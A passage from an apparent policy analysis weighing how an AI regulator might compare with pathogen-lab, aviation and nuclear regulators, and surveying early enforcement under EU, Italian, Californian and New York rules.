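*Certified Safe* treats the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator could examine each one closely. But a small industry also makes suspension harder. When the CDC closed the laboratory at Texas A&M, hundreds of others could continue their research. Boeing was one of only two large makers of aircraft like the MAX, and airlines had already built their schedules around it. An AI regulator would be in the FAA's position, because it would oversee a few large developers whose customers depend on them.

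AI also changes much faster. Of the seven laboratories whose registrations the Federal Select Agent Program approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019. The applicant may have caused some of that delay, but a model that waited five years for approval would be obsolete. The programme also approved 960 changes to existing registrations that year, about four for each registered laboratory, such as new rooms or new experiments. Developers alter their models far more often than that. Smith (2024) argued in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Long halts would also matter more for developers. Fort Detrick could wait eight months to return to full operation, but a developer that waited as long might find that its rivals had released a better generation of models.

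Pathogen inspectors can cite published guidelines when they find a problem. HHS OIG found that 73% of the biosafety problems inspectors recorded between 2013 and 2015 were departures from two sets of national guidelines. AI has no equivalent that both developers and officials accept, and Smith described the science of testing models as still in its infancy. The NRC and the FAA hesitated over uncertain risks despite having decades of engineering data, so an AI regulator with less data could easily do worse.

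Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than reactors or aircraft do, because anyone who steals a few cells can grow more, and counting the vials will not reveal the theft. For this reason the programme controls people as well as materials. At the end of 2024 it had approved 8,902 people for access, all of whom must pass an FBI check every three years. It rejected 18 applicants that year. An AI regulator could require similar checks on staff who can copy a model's weights. Suspended laboratories keep their pathogens locked up, and a regulator could apply a similar rule to a suspended developer's weights if it could confirm that nobody was running the model. However, thieves can copy weights without handling anything dangerous and send them abroad in hours.

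National rivalry is the largest difference. Closing Davis-Besse did not help a foreign power, but officials deciding whether to halt an American model would hear that the delay would let China catch up. People can make this argument in every case, and it will sometimes be true, so it is likely to make a regulator more timid than the NRC was. In 2019 foreign regulators pressed the FAA to act, because their groundings left it isolated. European officials could put similar pressure on Washington by restricting an American model first, though they would be slower to do so if Europe had no comparable model.

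### The first AI laws in force

AI laws are still too new to show much about whether regulators use their powers. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. By early December, it had requested information but did not appear to have announced any fine or market restriction. Doing so within four months would have been very quick for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

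A European regulator has used privacy law to stop a leading AI product. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day and restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority could act quickly because it had concrete failings to cite, OpenAI could fix them in weeks, and it did not have to decide whether the model was dangerous.

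California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the state's attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under it. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits that Illinois requires begin in January 2028.

The first public accusation under the California law came within weeks, in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A court would have to decide what the framework's wording meant, and OpenAI could rewrite the framework for its next model during the case. The state could win at most $1 million per violation, so an attorney general with other cases to bring has little reason to prioritize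 this one.
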